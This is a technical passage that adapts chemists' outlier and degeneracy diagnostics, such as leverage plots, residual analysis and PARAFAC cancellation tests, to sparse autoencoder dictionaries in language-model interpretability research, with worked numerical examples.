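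Leverages sum to the number of factors, so six factors fitted to 224 samples give an average of 6/224, or 0.027. The *Outlier detection* documentation for TLViz, a Python package for inspecting tensor models, lists several leverage cut-offs. One comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who showed that duplicating a sample with leverage 1/r lowers its leverage to 1/(r + 1). The reciprocal of a leverage is therefore a rough count of similar samples, and Huber suggested examining any sample above 0.5 or 0.2. Another rule sets the cut-off at twice the average. Rules based on p-values assume normally distributed scores, but real scores are seldom normal, and SAE codes never are because they are mostly zero.

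The other quantity is the squared residual of each sample:

r_i = Σ_j Σ_k (x_ijk − x̂_ijk)²

where x̂ is the model's reconstruction. For an SAE it is the first term of the training loss, taken for one token.

### Reading the two together

Chemists plot leverage against the squared residual. The worked example in TLViz's *Outlier detection with PARAFAC* simulates 20 samples with five true factors and alters three of the samples so that each lands in a different corner of the plot.

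| Leverage | Residual | Usual reading | Simulated case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Ordinary sample | The 17 unaltered samples |
| High | Low | Unusual sample that the model has bent to fit, or a valid extreme | Sample 3, tripled and then raised by a constant |
| Low | High | Sample that the model can't describe, with little effect on the factors | Sample 0, replaced by noise |
| High | High | Sample that distorts the factors and still fits badly | Sample 2, multiplied by ten, noise included |

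With all three outliers in the data, the similarity between the fitted and true factors was 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing sample 2 raised it to 0.67, and removing sample 3 as well raised it to 0.99. Removing sample 0 changed almost nothing, so a large residual alone is a weak reason to discard a sample. Adding a sixth factor would also have fixed the problem with sample 3, because it could have absorbed the constant.

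A sample with high leverage and a low residual is the hardest to judge, because it can either distort the model or be harmless. *MacroPARAFAC for handling rowwise and cellwise outliers in incomplete multi-way data* (Hubert and Hirari, 2024) analyses 27 laboratory mixtures of four known fluorophores, whose pure spectra were available for comparison. Samples 4, 12 and 16 had extreme scores because they contained a lot of tryptophan or hydroquinone, but they fitted the model well. Samples 2, 3 and 5 were so concentrated that their brightest readings were missing, and they badly distorted the spectrum that ordinary PARAFAC found for phenylalanine. Without those three, the fitted spectra closely resembled the pure ones.

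An outlier can also go undetected if it pulls the model towards itself, because this shrinks its own residual. Hubert and Hirari therefore estimate the loadings from a well-behaved majority of the samples and only then compute residuals for all of them. On their plot, samples 2, 3 and 5 stood out only by their residuals, whereas earlier robust methods had also given them extreme scores. The results differed because the methods computed the scores of outlying samples differently. A sample's place on the plot therefore depends partly on how its scores are computed, which in an SAE is determined by the encoder.

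In the San Francisco Bay data, Murphy and colleagues found three samples, numbers 205, 208 and 49, that stood out on the leverage plot. They then mapped the residual of sample 205 over the emission and excitation wavelengths. A good residual map has no consistent pattern, apart from small diagonal traces of scattered light, which the model ought to leave out. Sample 205's map had peaks next to troughs, which often means the model is using two or more poorly fitting factors for a single signal.

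For example, suppose a signal has brightness 1, 4, 8, 4, 1 at five neighbouring wavelengths, and the model approximates it with two factors, one on either side of the peak, contributing 2, 5, 2.5, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 2.5, 5, 2. Their sum is 2, 5, 5, 5, 2, which leaves a residual of −1, −1, 3, −1, −1. The total brightness is nearly right, but the model is too low at the peak and too high on both sides. If the model had missed the signal completely, the residual would have a peak without the troughs.

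Murphy and colleagues also computed leverages for the wavelengths and found high values near 340 nanometres in emission and near 250, 270 and 310 nanometres in excitation. This check is not useful for an overcomplete dictionary, because the decoder directions span the whole activation space and the same formula therefore gives every neuron a leverage of exactly 1.

### A dominant token and a rare latent

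For tokens the formula does carry over, with the codes of the SAE in place of the scores. Take one factor and 1,000 tokens, of which 999 have a score of 1 and one has a score of 50. With a single factor, leverage is the squared score divided by the sum of all squared scores, so the odd token has

h = 50² / (999 × 1² + 50²) = 2500/3499 ≈ 0.71

and every other token has 1/3499, or about 0.0003.

The effect on the learned direction is just as large. Suppose the ordinary activations point along a unit vector u and the odd one along another unit vector v. The least-squares direction is then

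(999u + 2500v) / 3499 ≈ 0.29u + 0.71v

One token has outweighed 999 others in determining the direction. The ordinary tokens have residuals of 0.71 times the distance between u and v, while the odd token's residual is 14.3 times that distance. Dividing the odd token's residual by its length of 50 reduces it to 0.29, so a plot of relative error would make the token that distorted the direction look like the best fitted.

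A token has a leverage of 1 if a latent fires on it and on no other token, whether the latent fires at a strength of 0.01 or 100. That latent's column in the code matrix has one nonzero entry, so refitting can set its decoder direction to whatever the other latents leave unexplained on the token, which reduces the token's residual to zero. For example, three tokens with the codes (1, 0.01), (1, 0) and (1, 0) have leverages of 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

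In chemistry, a leverage of 1 nearly always indicates a problem, because a factor found in only one sample can't be distinguished from that sample's noise. But a large dictionary is supposed to contain latents for rare things, and some of them will fire only once in any modest amount of text. More text can show which latents these are. If a latent fires on a second, similar token, the first token's leverage falls to about a half, and it keeps falling as more examples appear. A latent that never fires again has probably memorised one token.

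The computation is manageable, but it needs more tokens than latents, and the analyst must drop latents that never fire because a column of zeros makes AᵀA impossible to invert. With 16,384 live latents and five million tokens, the average leverage is about 0.003. Huber's cut-offs would flag almost nothing except rare latents, so twice the average is a better starting point.

### Very large activations

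Scores of 50 among scores of 1 are plausible. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes near-constant, extreme values that appear at a few fixed neurons, mostly at the first token of a text or at delimiters. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these values exceed typical ones by several orders of magnitude and hardly depend on the text's content. They act much like a constant built into the network and are closely associated with attention sinks, uninformative tokens that receive a large share of the network's attention.

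Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what these values do to SAEs. They trained SAEs with 64 active latents per token on the middle layers of ten models. Between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance of the activations lay along one direction, the first principal component. Calling that share w, the unexplained fraction of the variance splits into two parts:

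total = w × (fraction unexplained along the component) + (1 − w) × (fraction unexplained elsewhere)

An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so that direction adds almost nothing to the unexplained variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction's share of the total variance, w, was about 0.9989. The SAE left 33 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained, but this was only 0.0011 × 0.33, or 0.04 per cent, of the total. The usual score was therefore 99.96 per cent of variance explained, which could make the dictionary look nearly complete.

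The same problem affects some published dictionaries. Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside the main component was typically about twice the overall unexplained fraction in Google's Gemma Scope 2. It was only 2 to 5 per cent higher than the overall fraction in the typical dictionary from Gemma Scope, Llama Scope or OpenAI's GPT-2 collection. Normalising or leaving out extreme tokens explains part of the difference.

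Large activations also change which latents the SAE learns. Suppose an activation is (60, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) could rebuild it, but so could two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each active at 50, because their second coordinates cancel. Pairs tilted at other angles or into other dimensions work equally well. Training an SAE that keeps the k largest values doesn't favor any of these solutions, and runs from different random starts learn different ones. On GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the network's predictions had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

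The damage from removing one latent of the pair is misleading because most of the resulting error, (30, 40), lies outside the direction the pair reconstructs. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage across four models. A penalty on the sum of the codes favours the single aligned latent, whose code is 60, over the pair, whose codes sum to 100. Adding such a penalty on GPT-2 raised the share of top latents that matched across runs from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

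Whether a leverage plot would have caught the problem in the one-factor example depends on how many tokens have large scores. If eight tokens in 1,000 have a score of 50, each has a leverage of about 0.12, below both of Huber's cut-offs, though together they account for 95 per cent of the total leverage. If 8,000 tokens in a million have that score, each has a leverage of about 0.0001, but the group's share is the same. An analyst should therefore add up leverages by token position or type.

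Even the group's total leverage can look normal when some latents fire only on the large tokens. In Llama-3.1, Delisle and Tan counted 62 latents that reconstruct the dominant direction and fire almost exclusively on the first token. If first tokens used only those latents, their leverages would sum to at most 62, regardless of the number of first tokens. In a dictionary with 10,000 live latents, that is 0.6 per cent of all leverage. In text cut into sequences of 128 tokens, first tokens make up 0.8 per cent of the data, so their average leverage would be slightly below normal. Leverage depends on the pattern of the codes and does not reflect the size of an activation that has its own dedicated latents. A plot of each token's share of the total squared length would reveal these tokens immediately.

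Leaving out the first position does not always remove the dominant component. It cut the main component's share of variance from 97 to 3 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 96 to 92 per cent on Pythia-1.4B, and on Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed above 99 per cent. An SAE trained without extreme tokens also reconstructs them poorly. On GPT-2, such an SAE did as well as a standard one on ordinary tokens, but with the extreme tokens included, its squared error was 3.5 times the variance, which is worse than always predicting the mean.

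That failure matters because these values are part of how the network works, unlike scattered light in a water sample. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the output of one early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the network's prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9, while removing a random direction had no effect. In the three models where they counted, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on the dominant direction whenever a very large activation occurred. Their remedy is to subtract the dominant component, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error on the rest by 34 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 per cent on the other models.

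### What an SAE leaves behind

A fluorometer's readings contain random error, so a chemist can check whether a residual looks random. A network's activations contain no random error beyond rounding, so everything an SAE fails to reconstruct is something the network computed. Researchers therefore ask whether a better dictionary could have captured it. They test this with regression rather than by looking for a peak beside a trough in the residual, because neurons have no natural order.

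Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) set the pattern for this check in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 layers, fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error on 150,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear prediction of the error's squared length mostly explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in that length. They left out the first 200 tokens of every text, so very large activations at the first token can't explain these results.

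Some of an SAE's error should be predictable from the activation x. If the dictionary lacks a unit direction m, the error includes (m · x)m, which is a linear function of x. The residual of a principal component analysis is perfectly predictable for the same reason. An SAE that makes every reconstruction 10 per cent too short would also leave a predictable error, a tenth of the activation. Engels and colleagues ruled out this shrinkage as the main cause, because it would make the predicted error point along the activation, and the cosine between the two was only about 0.5.

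In the middle layers, the part of the SAE error that the linear map couldn't predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, while the predictable part shrank. A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of it unexplained, against 54 per cent for the predictable part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. This suggests that larger dictionaries alone won't remove the unpredictable part, though the gap between 59 and 54 per cent is modest and comes from one SAE's errors. A poor encoder is not the main cause, since replacing it with a slower search for the best codes reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

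Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a plot of residuals by token can help identify the tokens that a larger SAE is likely to reconstruct badly.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses per-input residuals to predict when an image classifier will be confidently wrong, comparing each input's residual with those of other inputs in the same class. An SAE reconstructed the activations slightly better than principal component analysis but predicted failures less well, scoring 0.73 against 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's explanation is that principal components leave every residual in the same fixed subspace, while an SAE picks different latents for each input and so leaves a different kind of residual each time. This makes SAE residuals harder to compare with one another than residuals from a chemist's model.

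### How much the error matters to the network

A small error can do a lot of harm if it lies in a direction the network relies on. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and found that this harmed the network's predictions more than random errors of the same length did. Engels and colleagues recount that in two follow-up studies that year, the effect disappeared when the random error pointed along the difference between two real activations. A direction drawn at random from thousands of dimensions mostly misses the directions in which activations vary, so Gurnee's baseline was probably too mild. On the current evidence, SAE error is about as harmful as a realistic disturbance of its size. Engels and colleagues also found that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error raised the network's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

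Later work has moved from measuring the size of the error to examining what it contains. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B, across 1,800 prompt-level results for each of three behaviours. It tests whether the effects of single latents predict their joint effect. The unexplained fraction of the activation was almost uncorrelated with errors in predicting the direction of the joint effect (−0.11 to −0.01). A residual computed on the behaviour itself correlated more strongly with these errors (0.27 to 0.43). Some of the error comes from interactions between latents, which plots of activation residuals cannot show.

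The two kinds of error can even move in opposite directions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) presents an SAE with nearly twice the reconstruction error of a standard one that keeps the k largest values, and its reconstructions also moved the network's output further from the original. Yet the network predicted the next token better with these reconstructions than with its original activations. *ScopeSAE* interprets this as the SAE discarding parts of the activation that don't help prediction. The improvement may be welcome in an application, but someone studying how the original network works needs reconstructions that preserve its behavior.

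Errors also matter when researchers trace how a network arrives at one particular answer. They often use transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input, and draw a graph in which the active latents are nodes and their effects on one another are edges. The graph also has error nodes, which hold the residual that the transcoders fail to reproduce. Nobody can say what an error node represents by inspecting it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that including these nodes makes the graph's model behave exactly like the network, but only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

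Two scores measure how much depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, giving more weight to nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that never passes through an error node. In a comparison of transcoder designs, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports completeness of 0.89 to 0.90 but replacement of only 0.58 to 0.62, so about two fifths of the influence from input to output passes through error nodes. Replacement is lower because small gaps compound along a path. If latents supply 90 per cent of the input at each of five steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the influence avoids error nodes.

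Neither score measures whether the nodes mean anything. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds the same kind of graph from ordinary neurons, and using all of them gives a replacement score of exactly 1 because nothing is left over. With 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than a reduced set of neurons, but transcoders that keep only the k largest values did not score higher.

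### Testing latents against a crosscoder's residual

A leftover can also show that a latent carries the wrong label. When researchers train a crosscoder on a base model and its chat version, they usually call a latent "chat-only" if its decoder direction in the base model has almost no length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which this goes wrong when training penalises the codes multiplied by the lengths of the decoder directions:

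- In complete shrinkage, the base model contains the feature more weakly. The penalty outweighs the gain from reconstructing it there, so its base direction shrinks to zero and the feature ends up in the base model's residual.
- In latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model. One shared latent and a pair of separate ones, each for one model, cost the same under the penalty, so training has no reason to prefer the shared latent.

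Their test, latent scaling, takes a supposedly chat-only latent with activation z_t on token t and chat direction d, and asks how much of it is present in some target y_t. It finds the β that minimises

Σ_t ‖β z_t d − y_t‖²

which has the solution

β = Σ_t z_t (d · y_t) / (‖d‖² Σ_t z_t²)

The method tests for shrinkage when the target is the base model's residual, and for decoupling when the target is the base model's reconstruction. Dividing each β by the chat model's corresponding β gives an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

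For example, suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 and activations of 2 and 4 on two tokens, and the base model's residuals on those tokens extend 1 and 2 units along that direction. Then β = (2 × 1 + 4 × 2)/(4 + 16) = 0.5. If the chat value is 1, the error ratio is 0.5. The base model contains the feature at half strength, and the crosscoder has left it in the residual. A chemist would recognise this as a residual shaped like a factor already in the model.

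On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the standard penalty produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. A second crosscoder, which kept only the largest activations across each batch, had almost none of this problem. To test whether the labels mattered, Minder and colleagues added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the real chat model's. For the second crosscoder, the half of the latents with the most chat-specific lengths closed 50 per cent of the gap on the first nine tokens measured, and the other half closed 6 per cent. For the penalised crosscoder, the lengths did not show which latents would close the gap, but ranking the same latents by latent scaling worked nearly as well as the lengths had for the second crosscoder, so the penalised crosscoder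 did contain good latents that the usual label had missed.

This seems to contradict the evidence on very large activations, where a penalty on the codes made the top latents stable and keeping the largest values made them unstable. Both results can hold, because a penalty discourages redundant latents that cancel but also erases weak contributions that are real. Delisle and Tan may offer a solution. They subtracted the dominant direction from both inputs of a crosscoder that keeps the largest values, which raised the matching of its top latents across runs from 3–4 per cent to 83–93 per cent.

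Latent scaling examines only residuals that resemble a latent already in the dictionary, but much of the rest still matters. Minder and colleagues found that, over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction closed 59 per cent of the gap between base and chat behaviour, and its residual alone closed slightly more. These shares can total more than 100 per cent because the network doesn't respond to each part separately. On the first nine tokens, the reconstruction did far better than the residual. In a follow-up post by the same group, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, an SAE trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations closed 88 per cent of the gap, and its residual closed 30 per cent. For comparing models, the crosscoder's residual therefore looks more like a flaw in the method than something unavoidable.

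### Blind spots of the two plots

A leverage plot can show that one token dominates a shared latent, or that a latent exists for just one token. It can't show whether that token is an error or a rare but genuine case, and it can miss a large group of similar outliers. A residual plot can show which tokens the dictionary fits poorly and, with regression, can expose a missing direction or a mislabelled latent. It doesn't show a problem when the dictionary fits well with the wrong latents.

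For an SAE, this last gap is wider than for PARAFAC, because two-way factors can rotate without changing any residual. Rotation leaves the leverages unchanged too, since for any invertible matrix T

AT(TᵀAᵀAT)⁻¹TᵀAᵀ = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

At a single excitation wavelength, the true spectra from the two-fluorophore example would therefore produce the same plots as their meaningless sum and difference. Similarly, a dictionary can produce a clean pair of plots even if its latents mix several features or cancel one another.

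## Detecting factors that cancel or duplicate each other

Leverage and residual plots can miss factors that cancel each other, so chemists compare the factors directly. In this fault, called degeneracy, two or more factors grow without limit while nearly cancelling, and only the small difference between them fits the data. Interpretability researchers have found latents with nearly opposite directions in several SAEs, but opposite directions alone don't show cancellation. Nobody appears to have published a pairwise test for cancellation between latents.

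### Why some arrays have no best fit

Take two vectors a and b of length 1, at right angles to each other, and write ⊗ for the product that builds an array from one vector per mode. Let

X = a⊗a⊗b + a⊗b⊗a + b⊗a⊗a

and approximate it with two factors:

X_n = n (a + b/n)⊗(a + b/n)⊗(a + b/n) − n a⊗a⊗a

When we multiply this out, the two a⊗a⊗a terms cancel and the terms with a single b add up to exactly X. The error is what remains:

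X_n − X = (1/n)(a⊗b⊗b + b⊗a⊗b + b⊗b⊗a) + (1/n²) b⊗b⊗b

If a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), then X is a 2 × 2 × 2 array with a 1 in three cells and a 0 in the other five. At n = 10 the cells are:

| Cells | Positive factor | Negative factor | Sum | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell, no b | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three cells, one b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three cells, two b's | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One cell, three b's | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

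At n = 10, the error is 10 per cent of the norm of X. The two factors have norms of about 10, while the norm of X is only 1.73. The cosine between a + b/n and a is 1/√(1 + 1/n²) in every mode. With the minus sign, the product of the three cosines is −(1 + 1/n²)^(−3/2), which is −0.985 at n = 10. At n = 100, the error falls to 1 per cent, the factor norms rise to about 100 and the product is −0.99985.

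Since the error can be as small as we like, a best two-factor fit would have to be exact, and an exact fit is impossible. To see why, cut X into its two slices along the third mode:

S₁ = [0 1; 1 0] and S₂ = [1 0; 0 0]

In an exact two-factor model, each slice would equal A D_k Bᵀ, where the 2 × 2 matrices A and B are shared by all slices and each slice has its own diagonal matrix D_k. Since S₁ is invertible, S₂S₁⁻¹ would equal A D₂D₁⁻¹ A⁻¹, which is diagonalisable. But S₂S₁⁻¹ is [0 1; 0 0], which is not diagonalisable. X therefore has no best two-factor fit, and a fitting program can keep improving its answer forever.

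The degenerate pair works like the derivative of a⊗a⊗a as a moves towards b, because it is the difference between two nearly equal products divided by a small step. The same kind of pair can appear in a PARAFAC model when a real spectrum drifts slightly, because a single factor can't represent a spectrum that changes shape.

*Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* (de Silva and Lim, 2008) proves that every three-way array that two factors can approach but never reach has the form of X, possibly with a different a and b in each mode. The larger set of arrays with no best two-factor fit has positive volume, so noisy data can fall in it by chance, and changing the error measure doesn't help. One-factor models and two-way tables always have a best fit. *On the non-existence of optimal solutions and the occurrence of "degeneracy"* (Krijnen, Dijkstra and Stegeman,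 2008) shows that when no best fit exists, any sequence of fits whose error falls steadily to its lower limit must become degenerate, so changing the algorithm can't prevent this kind of degeneracy.

### How chemists recognise it

For each pair of factors f and g, the analyst computes

t_fg = cos(a_f, a_g) × cos(b_f, b_g) × cos(c_f, c_g)

A value near −1 means that the two factors nearly cancel, and a value near +1 means that they nearly duplicate each other. Very slow convergence and norms that keep growing as the program runs are also signs of cancellation. Chemists call the region near a degenerate solution a swamp. Convergence is slow there because the loadings need larger and larger changes for smaller and smaller gains in fit (Paatero, 2000, *Construction and analysis of degenerate PARAFAC models*).

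A fit can also pass through a degenerate region, or swamp, on its way to a sound solution. Paatero built an array with an exact two-factor solution and started alternating least squares with a degenerate region between the starting point and the solution. After 340 steps the program had gone around the region and almost stopped. It then needed about 4,400 steps to cover half of the remaining distance. A different algorithm, which added a small penalty on the size of the loadings, got as far in 53 steps as alternating least squares did in 11,000. An analyst who sees a product near −1 should therefore run the fit for longer, or from other starting values, before concluding that the model is at fault.

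Data close to the boundary are harder to judge. Adding 0.01 to the last cell of X gives an array that two factors fit exactly:

5 (a + 0.1b)⊗(a + 0.1b)⊗(a + 0.1b) − 5 (a − 0.1b)⊗(a − 0.1b)⊗(a − 0.1b)

Their cosine product is −0.94. Subtracting 0.01 instead gives an array that needs three factors. With measurement error of that size, we can't tell from the data which case applies, and the large opposed factors are hard to interpret either way.

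### Remedies and what they can hide

A model with too many factors can fit noise with a spare pair, so the simplest remedy is to remove a factor, although this can also discard real structure. The best single factor explains only 44 per cent of the squared size of X, while the degenerate pair explains 99 per cent at n = 10. Three factors fit X exactly, but each mode contains a repeated vector, so each mode has k-rank 1 and Kruskal's condition for uniqueness fails.

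Non-negative factors can't cancel, which stops any of them from growing much larger than the data. Lim and Comon (2009), in *Nonnegative approximations of nonnegative tensors*, prove that a non-negative PARAFAC model of non-negative data always has a best fit. The constraint suits fluorescence, where negative spectra and concentrations are meaningless. *PARAFAC-Assisted Excitation–Emission Matrix Fluorescence for Minimal-Preparation Co-Determination of Norfloxacin and Metoclopramide*, a study of two drugs in urine, applies it in all three modes. But the constraint prevents cancellation without fixing what causes it. If a spectrum shifts from sample to sample, the constrained model still returns plausible-looking factors, and the misfit moves into the residuals. Running the unconstrained model once helps to catch such problems, by showing whether it degenerates.

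An orthogonality constraint works in a similar way. If two factors are orthogonal in even one mode, their cosine product is zero. When this holds for every pair, the squared norms of the factors add up to the squared norm of the fit, so no factor can grow without limit. In early experiments with real and simulated data, this constraint reduced the fit by a few percentage points and approximately recovered the true factors. However, most spectra are not orthogonal. The emission spectra (4, 1) and (1, 4) from the two-fluorophore example have a cosine of 0.47, so a model that forces them to be orthogonal must distort at least one.

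Bro, Engelsen and Nørgaard (2012) suggest dropping less important variables, scaling the data differently, or switching to a Tucker model, which is free of two-factor degeneracy but harder to interpret. A Tucker model can represent X with only the vectors a and b and a core with three ones. Penalising large loadings, as Paatero's faster program does, also keeps the factors finite. But if no best fit exists, their size depends on the penalty's strength.

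### Why non-negative codes do not prevent cancellation

An SAE fits a two-way table, but de Silva and Lim's exemption for such tables doesn't cover it. The exemption applies when scores and loadings can take either sign. In an SAE, the codes can't be negative but the decoder directions can point anywhere, and this combination brings the problem back.

Suppose that an SAE with two latents and no constant offset has to rebuild the activations (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 0). If the latents have decoder directions (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995), each one alone rebuilds one of the first two activations with an error of about 0.1. Together, with codes of 5 and 5, they rebuild (1, 0) exactly, because their second coordinates cancel. Changing the directions to (0.01, 0.99995) and (0.01, −0.99995) reduces the error to about 0.01 but raises the codes to 50. An exact fit to the first two activations would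 need the directions (0, 1) and (0, −1), which can't produce (1, 0). The error can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, so, as with X, there is no best fit. An offset of (−1, 0) would allow an exact fit in this small example, but a large dictionary has only one offset for all its latents.

The training rule determines how much this matters. An L1 penalty, the usual penalty on the sum of the codes, is 10 for the activation (1, 0) in the milder version of the example and 100 in the more extreme one, so it stops the growth. A TopK rule, which keeps the k largest codes, counts two active latents in both cases, regardless of their size. It discourages the pair only indirectly, because a single latent pointing along (1, 0) would free one of the k places. This fits the cancelling latents that Delisle and Tan found in TopK dictionaries and the stabilising effect of an added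 L1 penalty.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out the best L1 solution for a single variable that can go up or down. If the penalty is light and the variable sits at its minimum more than half the time, one latent is enough. Otherwise the best solution has two latents with opposite directions. These are never active together because the overlap would increase the L1 penalty, which depends on the sum of the codes. For example, codes of 3 and 0 represent a value of 3 with a sum of 3, while codes of 5 and 2 represent the same value with a sum of 7. Opposed directions are therefore a normal result of non-negative codes, and they signal cancellation only if both latents are active on the same tokens.

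### A pairwise test for latents

The counterpart of the chemists' product has one term for each of an SAE's two modes:

s_fg = cos(d_f, d_g) × Σ_t z_tf z_tg / √(Σ_t z_tf² Σ_t z_tg²)

The first term is the cosine between the decoder directions. The second is the correlation between the latents' activations over the tokens, computed without subtracting the means. Suppose two latents have opposite decoder directions and are active at the same strength on different halves of the tokens. If the means were subtracted, their correlation would be −1 and the product would be +1, the same as for duplicates. Without the subtraction, the correlation and the product are both 0.

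| Decoder directions | Activations | s_fg | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | On the same tokens | Near −1 | Cancelling pair |
| Opposed | On different tokens | Near 0 | Two sides of one variable |
| Aligned | On the same tokens, in proportion | Near +1 | Duplicates |
| Aligned | On different tokens | Near 0 | Possibly one feature split over several latents |

In the three-activation example, the decoder cosine is −0.98 and the activation correlation 0.96, so s_fg is −0.94.

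The test is weaker for partial cancellation. The pair (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) rebuilt a very large activation of (60, 0) with codes of 50 each. Its decoder cosine is only −0.28, although the component that cancels is 80 per cent as long as each latent's full contribution. A pairwise test can also understate cancellation within a group. Three equally active latents at 120 degrees to one another cancel completely, yet each pair has a cosine of only −0.5.

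A second measure, computed for each token, covers these cases:

ρ_t = Σ_f z_tf² ‖d_f‖² / ‖Σ_f z_tf d_f‖²

The ratio ρ_t is 1 when the active directions are at right angles, above 1 when they cancel on balance, and below 1 when they reinforce one another. The (60, 0) example gives 5,000/3,600, or about 1.4, and the pair with codes of 5 gives 50. Two identical latents that share an activation equally give 0.5. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so an analyst could use ρ_t to find tokens where the ratio is far from 1, then compute s_fg only for the latents active on them. These two measures apply the chemists' reasoning to SAEs, but their normal ranges in real dictionaries are unknown.

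### Do opposed latents fire together?

The best published material for the pairwise test concerns dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They gave each latent i an antipodality score:

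max over j ≠ i of cos(w_i, w_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)

where w is a latent's row of encoder weights. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. Two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked both cosines separately and found that the high scores came from pairs with both close to −1. They saw the same pattern in TopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2.

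Sun and colleagues don't report how often paired latents are active together, but the most useful clue in their results is that the encoder weights are opposed as well as the decoder directions. If one latent is active when w · h exceeds t₁ and its exact opposite is active when −w · h exceeds t₂, both can be active only when w · h lies between t₁ and −t₂, which requires t₁ + t₂ to be negative.

Both latents in a cancelling pair have to respond to the same activation, so the pair needs a different arrangement. In the three-activation example, encoder weights of (5, 1) and (5, −1) produce suitable codes. Their cosine is +0.92 and the decoder cosine is −0.98, so the product is about −0.90. The antipodality score would miss this pair because it takes the largest product for each latent. Searching for the most negative product instead would be a quick way to screen for cancellation using only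 the weights, though nobody appears to have tried it.

The activations that Sun and colleagues display also suggest that the latents in a pair alternate. In one pair from layer 12, the active latent changes with the topic, as when one text switches between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and another between healthcare and press conferences. For several such pairs, pushing the network towards one latent's direction reliably moved its continuation towards the topic on which that latent had been active in the same text. For one pair from layer 13, when the continuation changed topic, it changed in the expected direction in 81.5 per cent of cases. If the two latents mostly cancelled each other, we would not expect the choice of latent to affect the topic in this way.

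Firing rates are consistent with this reading. The dense latents are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens, so two of them need not overlap, whereas two latents each active on 60 per cent would have to overlap on at least 20 per cent. Dorrell's theory predicts the same ceiling of 50 per cent, but it assumes an L1 penalty and doesn't cover TopK dictionaries, where overlap is penalised less.

The evidence favours two halves of one variable over degeneracy for most of these pairs. Another experiment shows that the variables come from the network. Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE, which learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect. Neither result rules out cancellation in some pairs. Counting the tokens on which both latents are active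 would show whether it occurs, and takes little compute.

If opposed pairs are two halves of one variable, signed codes should make them unnecessary. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes keeping the k codes with the largest absolute values, so that a single latent can represent both positive and negative sentiment, for example. Nelson and colleagues found that this cut reconstruction error by 30 to 40 per cent on synthetic data and brought the dictionary much closer to the true one. On activations from a language model and a vision model, it reconstructed worse than ordinary TopK. This contradicts earlier work, perhaps because of differences in training. Signed codes also allow two aligned latents to cancel each other when their codes have opposite signs. The pairwise test still detects this because the activation correlation becomes negative.

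### Near-duplicate latents

The training rules affect duplicates and cancelling pairs in opposite ways. An L1 penalty is the same for one latent with a code of 3 as for two identical latents with codes of 1.5, and Minder and colleagues found the same equivalence in crosscoders. Under a TopK rule, the second copy takes a place that another latent could use.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for duplicates in TopK dictionaries with 8,192 latents, trained on Pythia-70M. About 0 per cent of the latents that were active often enough to measure were near-duplicates, whether k was 64, 128 or 256. For latents that reappeared after the SAE was retrained, the activations had a median correlation of at most 0.03 with those of the nearest latent in the same dictionary. Close decoder directions are therefore poor evidence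 of duplication unless the activations also match.

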